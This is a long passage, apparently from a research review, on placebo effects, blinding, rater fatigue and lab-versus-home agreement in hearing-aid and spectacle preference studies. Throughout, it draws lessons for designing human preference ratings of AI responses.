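On average, the participants rated the two periods equally, both in questionnaires at the end and in 1,235 short surveys on their phones. Yet when Wu and colleagues asked which fitting had performed better in daily life, 22 of the 30 named one, although they could have answered "no preference". Fourteen chose the long fitting and eight the short one. Most gave reasons related to sound quality, such as "The first fitting sounded clearer".

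Wu and colleagues count all 22 as influenced by a placebo effect, a change caused by the patient's beliefs about a treatment rather than by the treatment itself. That is a broad use of the term. If belief in thorough testing had produced the preferences, a clear majority should have preferred the long fitting, and a split of 14 to 8 could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a true preference of that size would require about 100 people with a preference. Some participants may have had a noisier three weeks with one fitting, or inserted the aids a little differently. Others may have assumed that two fittings in a comparison study must differ.

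The result still matters for anyone who relies on a single answer, because 73% of people reported a preference between identical settings. Confidence ratings would not have identified these baseless preferences. People who preferred the long fitting rated their certainty at 6.8 out of 10 and those who preferred the short one at 7.4, compared with 7.1 for people who reported no preference.

Younger and more agreeable participants were more likely to have a preference. This is weak evidence, because only eight people had no preference and Wu and colleagues tried every combination of seven personal characteristics before choosing the best one.

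The figure was even higher in the earlier experiments, where 34 of 40 people preferred one of two fittings that ended with the same settings. One fitting involved the patient in decisions, and the other treated the patient as a passive subject of measurement. According to Wu and colleagues, participants also reported more benefit from the fitting they preferred, with differences of 0.3 to 0.68 standard deviations.

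Those differences do not show that either fitting process helped. Comparing the preferred fitting with the rejected one groups the scores by each person's preference, not by process. If someone's ratings vary at random and they prefer the fitting from whichever fortnight went better, the preferred fitting will always score higher. Measuring the effect of the process requires comparing all the scores from one process with all those from the other, as Wu and colleagues did.

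A label can push people's preferences in one direction more strongly than a fitting process does. *The placebo effect and the influence of participant expectation* (2011) reports a trial in which researchers told 20 experienced hearing aid users that they were comparing a "new" aid with a "conventional" one. The two were acoustically identical, and the researchers balanced the order. Fifteen people preferred the "new" aid, five had no preference and nobody preferred the "conventional" one. Sound quality ratings averaged 9.12 for the "new" aid and 8.35 for the "conventional" one. In a repeat with 16 other users, 75% again preferred the "new" aid.

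The label may also affect performance. In the repeat trial, listeners scored 70.9% on a speech test with the "new" aid and 66.8% with the "conventional" one, possibly because they tried harder with the "new" aid. The difference in the original trial was smaller, 62.3% against 60.7%, and could have been due to chance. Wu and colleagues also describe a field trial in which people reported better results in daily life with aids labelled "digital" than with those labelled "conventional". All the aids were digital, and for some participants they were identical. That trial found no effect on speech tests.

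Testing more people would not have corrected the effect of the label, because everyone who responded to the word "new" moved in the same direction. A larger group would only have made the false result more convincing. In Wu and colleagues' fitting study, the preferences went both ways, so they mostly cancelled out in the average.

The remedy is blinding, which means hiding which option is which. A single-blind study hides this only from the participant, and a double-blind study also hides it from the tester. Folkeard and colleagues' study was single-blind, and the tester switched the programs by hand, so the tester's manner could have hinted at which program was which. Durr and colleagues' lens study came closer to double-blind, because the examiner who offered the two prescriptions had measured neither.

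Blinding removes the influence of a label, but some participants who do not know which hearing aid is new will still say that one sounds clearer when there is no difference between them. Trials that compare identical settings are needed to find out how many.

People's explanations for their choices can also be unreliable. Wu and colleagues' participants described differences in sound between identical settings, and participants in *Aligning to Illusions* praised an AI response they had rejected.

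For AI responses, the equivalent of the label is the model's name. Developers can easily hide it, and public leaderboards commonly do so until the rater has voted. To measure how much a name matters, a developer could show the same pairs to some raters with the correct names and to others with the names swapped. If l is the advantage of A's name over B's, the gap in log-odds is d + l with the correct names and d − l with them swapped.

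In a made-up example, 70% of raters choose A with the correct names and 55% choose it with the names swapped. The log-odds of choosing A are ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 and ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Half their sum gives the preference for A itself, d = 0.52, and half their difference gives the effect of the names, l = 0.32. Without names, the log-odds would be d, so about 63% of raters should choose A. The same method would work for a label such as "new version" or "written by a person".

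Hiding a chatbot's name may not be enough if raters recognise its style or the response mentions who made it. A developer can check by asking raters, after they have chosen, to guess which model wrote each response. If they guess better than chance, the blinding has partly failed. A developer's own employees are more likely than outside raters to recognise its model, and they may also want it to win.

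### Length and formatting

Length and formatting are harder to deal with because they are part of the response, so randomising the order and hiding the names does not change them.

Loudness causes a similar problem in hearing tests. Folkeard and colleagues found that speech with a wide range of pitches sounded louder than speech with a narrow range, which had to be 2.2 to 3.4 dB more intense before listeners put it in the same loudness category. Someone who preferred the full-range program may have liked the extra consonants, the extra loudness or both. Franck and colleagues dealt with this by matching their sounds for loudness. But some of a full-range program's added loudness comes from the sounds that make it useful, and turning the program down to match the narrow one makes those sounds harder to hear.

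A longer AI response may contain a necessary warning or padding. A developer can fit a statistical adjustment that subtracts a fixed amount of reward for extra length, but cannot tell from existing ratings how much of a longer response's advantage came from useful content. If good answers tend to be longer because they cover more, a full adjustment penalises them for covering more.

Changing the length on purpose gives better evidence. Suppose raters choose one chatbot's answers over another's 65% of the time, and the winning answers are twice as long. The developer then doubles the length of a set of answers without adding information and has raters compare the two versions. If the padded version wins 57% of the time, length alone accounts for ln(0.57/0.43) = 0.28 of the first chatbot's total log-odds advantage of ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. The remaining 0.34 corresponds to a preference of about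 58%, so in this invented case the first chatbot keeps roughly half its advantage.

The result depends on how the developer pads the answers. Repetition could annoy raters and make length look harmless, while padding that makes the explanation clearer could make length look more valuable than it is. The size of the effect may also vary between tasks, since a long reply is odd after a greeting but may be reassuring after a legal question.

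To test the effect of formatting, the developer can remove the headings, bold type and bullet points from one version of a response and keep the words the same. Any difference in raters' choices must then come from the layout. Such a difference is not necessarily a bias, because numbered steps can help someone follow a recipe. Stripping the formatting from every response before rating avoids rewarding decoration, but it also prevents the reward model from learning when a list or table would help the reader.

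## Fatigue and the number of comparisons a person can give

Reversing the order of a pair, repeating it and adding trials with no change all guard against error, but each takes more of a person's time. Comparing every pair among n settings requires n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so eight gain levels need 28 before any repeats. Houben and colleagues tested ten noise-reduction strengths, which make 45 pairs, and reversing the order and repeating pairs raised the total to 180 comparisons.

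### What researchers ask of listeners

Children get much shorter sessions. Picou, Branscome and colleagues (2026), in *Do Adolescent Hearing Aid Users Prefer Digital Noise Reduction to Be Activated?*, tested hearing-aid users aged 10 to 17. The aids' noise reduction strength ranged from 0 to 20. If every whole number counts as a setting, comparing every pair once would take 210 comparisons. To save time, the researchers tested only "off", "weak" and "strong", and played each of the three pairs six times.

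Adults often give ten times as many answers. In *Individual Listener Preference for Strength of Single-Microphone Noise-Reduction*, twelve people with hearing loss compared 12 versions of noisy speech that differed in how much noise and distortion they contained. Each listener judged all 66 possible pairs three times, for a total of 198 comparisons.

| Study | What listeners compared | Comparisons per person | Time and breaks |
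|---|---|---|---|
| Picou and colleagues | 3 noise-reduction strengths | 18 | About 6 seconds of speech per pair |
| Ni and colleagues | 8 gain levels, in five bands at once | 28 | Under 10 minutes |
| Houben and colleagues | 10 noise-reduction strengths | 180 | About 1.5 hours, no pause between the two runs |
| *Individual Listener Preference for Strength of Single-Microphone Noise-Reduction* | 12 versions of noisy speech | 198 | Three runs of 66 |
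| *Relating hearing loss and executive functions to hearing aid users' preference* | 6 settings at 3 noise levels | 180 or 225 | Rounds of 45 over two 1.5-hour visits, with 5-minute breaks |
| Whitmer and colleagues | 13 gain conditions at 3 durations | 390 | Three blocks of 130 with breaks |

The number of comparisons is only a rough measure of effort. The listeners who did rounds of 45, aged 60 to 82, took about 20 minutes per round, or 27 seconds per comparison. Whitmer and colleagues' pairs lasted 8 seconds on average, so 390 pairs contain 52 minutes of sound.

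The standard eye refraction in *Evaluation of the Performance of Algorithm-Based Methods for Subjective Refraction* took 9.5 minutes, about half as long as one round in the study of older listeners.

### How many comparisons one person needs

Houben and colleagues used their 180 answers per listener to work out how many answers a clinic would need. They sorted the 30 listeners by their choices into three groups, which preferred no noise reduction, a medium strength of about 11 dB, or the maximum of 18 dB. For each listener, they took 40 answers that compared settings typical of the three groups, drew between 5 and 40 of these at random, and checked whether the sample put the listener in the same group as the full set did. They ran this simulation 500 times.

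For most listeners who wanted no noise reduction or the maximum, 10 to 20 comparisons were nearly always enough to identify the right group. Listeners in the middle group were harder to place. Eight of them needed more than 20 comparisons to reach 80% accuracy, or never reached it. Five listeners, most of them in the middle group, never reached 50%, when random guessing among the three groups would be right a third of the time. Using all 40 of their answers still put these five in the wrong group, so repeating the same questions might not have helped. Houben and colleagues suggest that they may have needed a wider range of settings.

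For clinics, Houben and colleagues recommend about 15 comparisons, which would take 5 to 10 minutes, and the medium setting if the result is unclear. Fifteen may be too few for new patients, because the simulation sampled its answers from the same 180 that had defined the right group. But the simulation also drew pairs at random, and a program that chose each pair based on earlier answers, as some hearing-aid searches do, could need fewer.

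Lack of time may be why audiologists rarely use paired comparisons, as Houben and colleagues think, but the survey they cite for current practice did not test this. In *Survey of Current Practice in the Fitting and Fine-Tuning*, Anderson, Arehart and Souza (2018) asked audiologists in the United States how they were most likely to set noise reduction at a first fitting. Respondents could choose the manufacturer's default, their own expertise, "other approach" or leaving the feature off. Paired comparison was not on the list, and the survey did not ask for reasons. So the large majority who relied on the default or their own expertise had not necessarily rejected paired comparisons as too slow.

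Anderson and colleagues point instead to a lack of guidelines. Their results for gain support this, because prescription formulas exist for gain and about half of the audiologists used one. At later visits, 96% of audiologists also used the patient's report to adjust noise reduction.

### Whether answers get worse

Hearing researchers assume fatigue more often than they measure it. They schedule breaks and test fewer settings to limit it, then average the answers over the whole session. Whitmer and colleagues also randomised the order of their trials, which spreads late answers evenly across the gain conditions. Fatigue therefore cannot make one condition look worse than another, but any decline appears only as extra random error.

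*Individual Listener Preference for Strength of Single-Microphone Noise-Reduction* makes a check possible because it gives each listener's consistency in each of the three runs. The measure counts circular triads, in which a listener prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. Twelve sounds form 220 groups of three, of which at most 70 can be circular. If d is the number of circular triads, the coefficient of consistency is

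ζ = 1 − d/70

A listener who guessed throughout would produce about 55 circular triads and score 0.21. The twelve listeners averaged 0.80 in the first run, 0.81 in the second and 0.85 in the third, so their average number of circular triads fell from about 14 to about 10. Eight listeners were more consistent in the third run than in the first, two were equally consistent in both and two were less consistent. The improvement could be due to chance, but a large average decline is unlikely.

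However, one listener's score fell from 0.81 to 0.49 in the second run and recovered to 0.71 in the third. A run's average could also hide a decline between its first and last comparisons. And a tired listener might become more consistent by using a simpler rule, such as always choosing the version with less noise.

Repeated eye examinations show no decline either, but they are short. Salvador-Roger and colleagues had people refract themselves three times in a row, and neither the average prescription nor acuity changed significantly. They report that participants got faster with practice, but their statistical test found no significant difference in duration between the three attempts. *Repeatability of Aberrometry-Based Automated Subjective Refraction in Healthy and Keratoconus Subjects* gives stronger evidence that people get faster with practice. Over three sessions of machine-guided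 refraction, the time taken fell significantly while the prescription stayed about the same, both in people with healthy eyes and in people with keratoconus, a disease that makes the cornea bulge into a cone.

Longer vision tests do show a decline. *Evaluation of Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Measurement Methods* measured the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. In a test that took about 24 minutes, this rate was 0.8 Hz lower in the last ten runs than in the first ten, a barely statistically significant difference. The study found little or no sign of fatigue in a 6-minute method, but it judged this from a weak correlation between the number of runs and the final result, not by comparing early and late answers.

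In *Comparing a head-mounted virtual reality perimeter and the Humphrey Field Analyzer*, people repeated a visual-field test, which measures how faint a light they can see at different points in their view. On the standard machine, the average score worsened by 0.96 dB (decibels here measure light) from the first test to the second and by another 0.27 dB from the second to the third, even though participants could take breaks. They also did tests on a second device during the same visit, so the decline reflects the effort of more than three tests.

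Both of these tests measure detection, not preference. A lapse of attention during them usually means a missed signal, which lowers the score. In a paired comparison, a lapse leads to a guess that is right half the time, so the same fatigue would be harder to notice.

It is also unclear whether older people tire sooner. The adolescents made 18 comparisons and the listeners aged 60 to 82 made about 200, with different sounds and breaks, so the two groups can't be compared directly. Salvador-Roger and colleagues' participants were 29 on average, so their steady results are weak evidence of how a 75-year-old would do. To find out, researchers would have to give younger and older people the same long session and compare how their answers change.

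### Tiredness, boredom, learning and adaptation

A decline may come from sensory adaptation or boredom rather than tiredness. Looking at a flickering light for a long time can make the eye less sensitive to flicker even if the person is wide awake, and the ear can also adapt to continuous sound. Boredom is a particular concern in hearing tests. Houben and colleagues used four sentences for all 180 comparisons, and Picou and colleagues used the same two sentences every time. Whitmer and colleagues used a continuous story, which they felt kept listeners more engaged, though they add that an interesting story may have distracted people from judging the sound.

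Learning can cancel out the other effects. If practice raises the share of correct answers by five percentage points over an hour and tiredness lowers it by five, the researcher sees no change. A long practice session before the test would reduce this problem, but people would also start to tire earlier.

Researchers could separate these causes by varying what listeners do halfway through a session. Some could rest in silence, some could do a demanding reading task in silence, and others could continue at once with new recordings. Silence should let the ear recover in the first two groups, but only the listeners who rested should be less tired. If answers improve with new recordings and no rest, the likely cause is boredom. What listeners have learned should remain after a short break.

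### Shorter sessions and late repeats

The simplest remedy is to compare fewer settings that differ more. Going from ten settings to three reduces the number of pairs from 45 to 3 and makes each difference easier to hear. However, the person's favourite may lie between the settings that remain.

More answers can make the result worse if people are tired. Suppose a listener picks the better of two settings 80% of the time while fresh, so the majority of five answers is right 94% of the time. If the listener then tires and gives six more answers at 55% accuracy, the majority of all eleven is right only 88% of the time. An analyst could give the late answers less weight, but would first need to know how much less accurate they were.

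A clinician can also stop as soon as the answer is clear. Houben and colleagues note that someone who has chosen no noise reduction over strong noise reduction six times is unlikely to reveal anything new the seventh time. One possible rule is to stop when one setting has three more wins than the other. For a listener who picks the better setting 80% of the time, this takes about five comparisons on average and gives the right answer 98% of the time. That is more accurate than always asking five times, because the clinician asks fewer questions when the preference is clear and more when it is in doubt.

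The rule does not work for someone without a preference. If a listener guesses, one setting will still get three wins ahead eventually, after nine comparisons on average. The clinician therefore needs a limit on the number of comparisons and a default to use if neither setting has won by then, such as Houben and colleagues' medium setting. Even with a limit of seven comparisons, one setting would still win for 58% of guessers. Choosing that setting does little harm if both suit the listener, but the clinician should not record the result as a preference.

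To detect a decline in reliability, researchers can repeat one set of pairs within the first part of the session and a similar set within the last part, with the same gap between presentations in both sets. If test-retest agreement is 80% early and 70% late, answers have become less reliable. Repeating only the opening pairs at the end is not enough, because a changed answer could mean that the person was inconsistent from the start.

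This check works for groups but not for individuals. Reliably detecting a fall in agreement from 80% to 70% takes about 300 repeated pairs in each part of the session. Thirty people could supply these if each repeated ten pairs early and ten late. One person's agreement could easily fall from eight pairs in ten to seven by chance.

### What changes when raters read long answers

People who rate AI outputs can have a very different workload. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. A person who reads 240 words a minute would need more than three minutes to read two 400-word chatbot answers, before any fact-checking. At 18 pairs an hour, 198 comparisons would take 11 hours of reading. The hearing studies don't show how many of these pairs a rater can judge well, because their listeners heard a few seconds of speech and had nothing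 to look up.

Long answers also give raters more reason to take shortcuts. A rater who spends 40 seconds on those 800 words would have to read 1,200 words a minute to finish them, so they have probably skipped most of the text. They may be choosing by length, layout or the opening paragraph. But gradually spending less time on each pair doesn't by itself show that a rater is taking shortcuts, since the people in the refraction study also became faster and their results didn't change.

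A developer could check whether raters are tiring by placing factual errors near the end of some answers, both early and late in a shift. If raters speed up and still notice the errors, they have probably become more efficient. If they notice fewer errors late in the shift, the developer should shorten the shift. Repeating pairs would not reveal this fatigue, because a rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice twice.

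Planted errors would not expose a rater who asks another chatbot to choose, since the chatbot may find the errors too. The developer could compare each rater's choices with those of widely used chatbots and see whether agreement rises during the shift. A rise would be a reason to investigate but not proof that the rater used a chatbot, because the rater may have become better at applying the same criteria. Using a chatbot is a problem even if its choices are good, because the reward model would learn the chatbot's preferences while the developer believed they were the rater's.

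## Whether the setting preferred in the clinic helps in daily life

A patient can compare two hearing-aid settings carefully and choose the same one every time, yet find that it does not suit them in daily life. A setting that sounded clear in the clinic may be tiring in a busy kitchen. The patient may also still like a setting that does not help them understand more speech. Researchers check for these problems with field trials, in which people use a device or setting in daily life and report on it.

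### Preferences in the laboratory and at home

*Predicting individual hearing-aid preference in the field using laboratory paired comparisons* (Dahlquist, Larsson and colleagues, 2015) tested whether laboratory choices predict what people prefer in daily life. In a double-blind field trial, twenty people with hearing loss spent two weeks with hearing aids that held two gain settings. They kept a diary of which setting they preferred in situations they selected themselves, and named an overall favourite in an interview at the end. In the laboratory, they made paired comparisons of the two settings, judging preference, speech intelligibility, comfort and loudness.

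Laboratory and home results agreed well for the group as a whole, but a person's laboratory choices did not predict their preference at home. Suppose 60% of people prefer setting A in the laboratory and 60% prefer it at home. If each person's two preferences are unrelated, only 52% of people (0.6² + 0.4²) prefer the same setting in both places, even though the group results match exactly. A manufacturer could still rely on the laboratory result to choose one default for all its customers, but an audiologist could not rely on it to fit an individual customer.

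Dahlquist and colleagues worked at a research centre of the hearing-aid maker Widex, and the same group later tried a more realistic laboratory test. In *LEAP, a new laboratory test for evaluating auditory preference*, Smeds, Dahlquist and colleagues (2019) gave Widex aids with two programs, settings A and B, to ten experienced hearing-aid users aged 53 to 87. Setting B had 6 to 8 dB less gain between 1,000 and 2,000 Hz. For two weeks, a phone prompted the participants every 90 minutes to compare the programs and report which they preferred and what they were doing. They could also answer that they heard no difference, or heard one but had no preference. They made 1,044 entries, 64% of which included a comparison.

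The participants then compared the same programs in an ordinary office. They talked with one or two other people in quiet, talked with one person in canteen noise, watched television, and vacuumed macaroni off the floor. Most also tried a couple of situations from their own two weeks. They did all of this twice, which took 56 minutes on average, and gave the same answer both times in 80% of the standard comparisons.

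Eight of the ten preferred the same setting overall in the office as at home. But when asked after the field trial which setting they would keep, eight chose A and two chose B. If preferences split that way in both places, about seven people in ten would match by chance (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The field trial also came first, and each setting kept its program number throughout, so someone who had decided at home that program 1 was better could choose program 1 again in the office. Smeds and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend shuffling the programs between rounds.

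The phone entries are more useful for explaining why home and laboratory preferences can differ. Participants generally preferred A for conversation and for focused listening, such as watching television, and B when they were not listening to anything in particular. Nearly half of the home entries involved this last situation, but only one of the five standard office tasks did.

Suppose a listener picks A in 65% of comparisons during conversation or focused listening and in 30% of comparisons at other times. In the five office tasks, the listener picks A 58% of the time:

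0.80 × 65% + 0.20 × 30% = 58%

At home, where conversation and focused listening made up 53% of entries, the figure is 49%:

0.53 × 65% + 0.47 × 30% ≈ 49%

The listener narrowly prefers A in the office and B at home without changing their mind about anything. AI developers can get the same kind of reversal if raters judge a different mix of questions from the one users ask.

Weighting the office answers by how often each situation occurs at home would correct this example, but the most frequent situations are not always the most important. Someone may spend hours a day reading with their hearing aids on but care more about ten minutes with a doctor. Passive listening is also hard to test, because a person comparing two programs is no longer listening passively.

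An audiologist could give this listener both programs, but that helps only if the listener switches between them. Picou and colleagues gave adolescent hearing-aid users a phone app with a slider for noise reduction, and the results suggest many would rarely use it.

In the double-blind laboratory comparisons, 12 of the 15 participants who completed the study (80%) preferred noise reduction on. Seven preferred the strong setting and five the weak one. Picou and colleagues report that 12 is significantly more than half of 15. However, noise reduction was on in two of the three settings, so a participant who guessed would end up with one of those two about two times in three. If all 15 had guessed, there would be about a one in five chance that 12 or more ended up with noise reduction on.

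The slider gives better evidence of a preference in the laboratory, though participants could see what they were adjusting. Positions above 57% of the slider's width turned the feature on. While listening to a story in noise, participants set the slider to 71% on average at the first visit and 78% at the second, both significantly above 57%. Between the visits, they wore the aids at home for a week and saved the slider setting they liked in noisy places. The average saved setting was 60%, not significantly different from off.

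This does not show that the participants wanted noise reduction off at home. Four of the 15 saved no setting, two because the app failed and two because they did not follow the instructions. All four had preferred noise reduction in the laboratory. The other 11 varied so much that the true average could be anywhere from about 42% to 78%, a range that includes both laboratory averages. Four of the 15 participants used the slider only once or twice all week, so some saved settings may just be where the slider already was.

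If the difference is real, the situations probably explain it better than adaptation does, because the participants turned the slider up again when they returned to the laboratory. Picou and colleagues chose laboratory noise levels at which the strong setting would be fully active. The feature reduces sound from behind, where some of the laboratory noise came from. At home, the noise may have been quieter or come from the front.

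Sonova, which makes the Phonak aids used in the study, supported the research and employed some of the authors. The authors suggest turning noise reduction on by default, perhaps at the weak setting, and letting users change it in the app. Their laboratory results support this as a low-risk choice, but the week at home does not show that users will prefer it there.

### Preferences that change over weeks

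A laboratory comparison takes minutes, but a person may need weeks to get used to a new device. Croucamp, Frisby and colleagues (2025), in *Preset Hearing Aid Program Selection in Low-Income Communities*, followed 36 South African adults with an average age of 76. Community health workers fitted them with hearing aids that had four ready-made programs. Each participant tried all four during a conversation, chose one and could switch at any time. The health workers recorded which program each participant was using at the fitting and after two weeks, two months and six months.

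Of the 26 participants with complete records, 19 changed program at least once. (The abstract's figure of 80.6% apparently counts people who missed visits as having changed.) At the fitting, the most popular program was for high-pitched hearing loss, a type of loss that more than half of the participants had. At six months, the most popular program was for low-pitched loss, which only one participant had, and only in the left ear.

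Croucamp and colleagues suggest that users may have put comfort first. They also cite evidence that people usually get used to hearing aids within about 12 weeks, but the timing of the changes fits this only loosely. Among 28 people who attended both later visits, 11 had changed program in the first two months and 15 did so in the next four, when adaptation should have been mostly over. The second period was twice as long, so the monthly rate of change did fall. But with only a few recorded visits, nobody can tell a lasting change in preference from a temporary switch, such as one made for a bus ride.

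The users also seem to have moved away from what an audiologist would advise, though less than the published percentages imply. Two audiologists later chose the most suitable program for each person using only the hearing tests. For the left ear, 15 participants were using the program the audiologists chose at the fitting, and 10 were using it at six months. Croucamp and colleagues report these as 42% and 28% of all 36 participants. Among participants whose program the health workers recorded, the shares were 43% and 34%. The change over time was not statistically significant.

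New glasses also take getting used to. *Development and preliminary psychometric evaluation of a spectacle trial-wear questionnaire* notes that people may keep adapting to a new correction for astigmatism after they first try it. A patient walking around the office in a trial frame can therefore notice that the floor looks tilted, but can't tell whether it will still look tilted in a week.

Researchers could separate adaptation from inconsistency by repeating the same blind comparison after a day, two weeks and two months. If people are adapting, most of their answers should move in the same direction and then settle.

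### Liking a setting and benefiting from it

Even a preference that lasts at home may not come with a measurable benefit. Picou and colleagues also asked their participants to repeat sentences in noise with each noise-reduction setting. They needed the speech to be about 1 dB louder than the noise to get half of the sentences right, and this figure differed by only about 0.01 dB between the off, weak and strong settings.

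Picou and colleagues cite reviews that found the same pattern in both adults and children, who liked noise reduction but did not understand more speech with it. They also cite studies suggesting that noise reduction may reduce listening effort and help children learn new words. The experimenter had asked participants which program made it easier to listen, so their preference may reflect a benefit that a sentence test does not measure. To check, researchers would have to measure effort separately, for example by testing how well someone does a second task while listening.

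Another trial measured relief from tinnitus, a ringing or hissing heard without any external sound. In *Hearing Aid Amplification Schemes Adjusted to Tinnitus Pitch*, Santacruz, de Kleine and van Dijk (2025) gave 18 experienced hearing-aid users three settings for four weeks each in a double-blind trial. One setting followed the NAL-NL2 formula, one removed amplification around the pitch of the person's tinnitus, and one added 5 dB there. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each period about how much the tinnitus affected their lives, and ranked the settings at the end.

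Five of the 18 participants had no preference. Of the other 13, nine preferred the setting with which their tinnitus score was best. With three settings to choose from, guessing would produce four or five matches, and nine or more would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. Santacruz and colleagues used a more general test of association, and their result was not significant.

However, participants ranked the settings by how their tinnitus had been, and the questionnaire asked about the same thing. The matches therefore show that people described their tinnitus consistently, which is weaker evidence than an independent measure of benefit. The best score may not identify the most helpful setting either, because the questionnaire covered only the week before each visit. Some participants described a couple of bad weeks with a new setting, then substantial relief in the third or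 fourth, which a two-week trial would have missed.

In *The Effects of Service-Delivery Model and Purchase Price on Hearing-Aid Outcomes*, Humes, Rogers and colleagues (2017) tested how much people like hearing aids that hardly amplify. They randomly assigned older adults who had never worn hearing aids to three groups, and 154 people completed the six-week trial. Everyone received the same model. Audiologists fitted the first group according to NAL-NL2. People in the second group chose for themselves among three ready-made settings. The third group had the same appointments as the first, but their aids were placebos, programmed to add almost no gain.

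| | Fitted by audiologist | Self-chosen | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned to keep the aids | 81% | 55% | 36% |
| Average daily use | 7.1 hours | 6.1 hours | 6.0 hours |
| Self-reported improvement in communication | 17 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| Improvement on a speech test in noise | 21 points | 27 points | 9 points |

More than a third of the placebo users planned to keep their aids before anyone told them which group they were in. The placebo group also wore their aids almost as long each day as the other groups did, and the differences were not significant. An audiologist who treats six hours of daily use as proof of benefit could therefore be wrong.

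Some of the placebo aids did help on the speech test. Of the 50 people in that group, 18 had aids with directional microphones, which pick up less sound from behind, where the test noise came from. Those 18 people improved by 19 points, compared with 3 points for the rest.

The users' judgments were still informative on average. They were more than twice as likely to want real, professionally fitted aids as placebos. In the placebo group, 38% gave lack of benefit as their reason for not planning to keep the aids or being undecided, compared with 2% of the professionally fitted group.

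Willingness to keep a hearing aid also depends on more than its sound. The self-choosers improved at least as much on the speech test as the people fitted by audiologists, but fewer wanted to keep the aids. The self-choosers had not received the lesson of 45 to 60 minutes that the other groups had on using and caring for them. Price mattered too. Some participants paid $3,600 for the pair and others $600, with a refund if they returned them. Of the 20 people who eventually returned theirs, 17 had paid the higher price.

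### Comfort and fine-tuning

The self-choosers tried the three ready-made settings with recorded speech, music and everyday sounds, and most chose the mildest. Humes and colleagues worked out which setting was closest to each person's hearing test. For the left ear, 15 of the 51 participants had chosen that setting, 31 had chosen one with less gain and five had chosen one with more. Picking at random would have produced about 17 matches.

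One likely reason is comfort, since treble can sound harsh to someone who has heard little of it for years. Croucamp and colleagues cite evidence that many new users prefer slightly less gain than the formulas prescribe, even when more gain would make speech clearer.

It is unclear whether choosing less gain harmed the self-choosers. Their speech scores were good. After the trial, audiologists reprogrammed nearly all of their aids to match the formula. Four to five weeks later, these users reported better communication and more satisfaction, but their improvement on the speech test had not grown significantly. By then they knew which group they had been in and had received the lesson they had missed earlier, so the better reports could be due to the lesson, their expectations or the extra gain.

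A comfortable setting might help more than a stronger one if the patient wears the hearing aid longer each day. An improvement of 15 points for eight hours a day could be worth more than one of 20 points for four hours. This is a reasonable argument for following a patient's preference, but Humes and colleagues' trial gives it little support, because daily use hardly differed between real and placebo aids.

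The new users in Humes and colleagues' first group wore hearing aids for six weeks without fine-tuning. At the fitting, the audiologist played loud tones and lowered the maximum output wherever the patient found the tones uncomfortable. After that, the programming stayed the same, although participants could adjust the overall volume. Of the 53 people in this group, five then returned the aids, four asked for adjustments and another trial period, and 44 bought them as they were.

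More people may ask for adjustments if clinicians offer them early. In the tinnitus trial, nine of the 18 participants had the gain adjusted at an optional appointment in the first two weeks. They were experienced users, so they may have been comparing the new aids with their old ones. Neither trial compared fine-tuned settings with unadjusted ones, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the adjustments help.

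### Glasses that patients bring back

Optometrists get some evidence about daily life without running a trial, because patients who cannot tolerate new glasses can bring them back. *Spectacle non-tolerance in clinical practice* (Bist, Kaphle and colleagues, 2021) combined five studies with 205,478 participants and found that this happened in 2.1% of cases (plausible range 1.6% to 2.7%). About 47% of the problems came from an error in the refraction and about 10% from a failure to adapt. The rest had causes such as poor communication, mistakes in making the glasses, or eye disease. Refraction errors therefore led to complaints from only about 1% of patients.

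In *What are the causes of non‐tolerance to new spectacles*, Beesley, Davey and Elliott (2022) analysed 279 return visits, or rechecks, at practices in one large UK group to find out why patients came back. The total includes an estimated 18 visits for minor adjustments that staff had not recorded at the time. Half of the patients complained within a week of getting their glasses, and the most common complaint was blurred distance vision.

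| Main cause of the recheck | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the refraction | 200 | 72% |
| Failure to adapt to an accurate prescription | 42 | 15% |
| Type of lens | 16 | 6% |
| Eye disease | 14 | 5% |
| Data entry | 7 | 3% |

Two of the authors judged these causes from the case records. One of them owned the practice that supplied 199 of the 261 completed forms. The causes are also difficult to judge, because in 86% of the prescription-related cases the new prescription differed from the rejected one by 0.50 D or less, which is within the usual variation between two optometrists. The patient's symptoms are better evidence of an error, since they show that the first prescription did not work well in daily life.

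Changes to the cylinder were the most common kind of error. Too much plus power or too little minus power was more than twice as common as the opposite. Optometrists who always "push the plus" would tend to make this error. The length of the room may add to it, because a lens that focuses perfectly on a chart 6 metres away has 1/6 D, or about 0.17 D, too much plus power for objects in the far distance.

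In 96 of the 279 cases, the patient had reported no symptoms with their old glasses at the original examination. These patients may well have preferred the new lenses on the letter chart even though they had been content with the old ones at home. Beesley and colleagues estimate that optometrists could have avoided a third of all rechecks by following the maxim "if it ain't broke, don't fix it", or by making no more than half the change in prescription.

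Some of the follow-up calls support this advice. Beesley and colleagues looked at patients who originally had no symptoms, or none when looking into the distance. When the recheck brought the prescription at least halfway back to the old one, 30 of the 31 patients whom staff reached were happy. When it kept more of the change, 30 of 37 were. The difference is in the expected direction, but with only eight unhappy patients it could easily be chance.

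The estimate also leaves out everyone who did not come back. Rechecks followed 2.3% of examinations, so a third of rechecks is about 8 per 1,000 examinations. To prevent those eight, optometrists would have to keep the old lens power for every patient without symptoms, including people whose sight had worsened too gradually to notice. Beesley and colleagues recognise that such patients can benefit from a small change. A trial could measure how many benefit by giving patients without symptoms either their old power or the new one, without telling them which.

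Returns may also be rare because unhappy patients don't come back. Beesley and colleagues describe those who do as probably "the tip of the iceberg". *Compliance and Determinants of Spectacle Wear Among Moroccan Adults* reports the reasons 168 people gave for not wearing their glasses as advised. Forgetting was the most common (34%), but 30% saw no improvement with the glasses, 21% found them uncomfortable and 14% had trouble adapting. Patients like these may never appear in an optometrist's complaint records. But these figures cover only people who did not wear their glasses as advised, so they do not show how common such problems are among all patients.

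In the UK practices, 3.9% of people who bought glasses came back for a recheck, but some unhappy buyers may not have returned. If only one in five unhappy buyers returned, about 20% of all buyers would be unhappy. For half of all buyers to be unhappy, only one in 13 unhappy buyers could have returned, which seems unlikely because practices often replace lenses free of charge. So most patients probably find their new glasses acceptable, though the share who don't could be several times the recheck rate.

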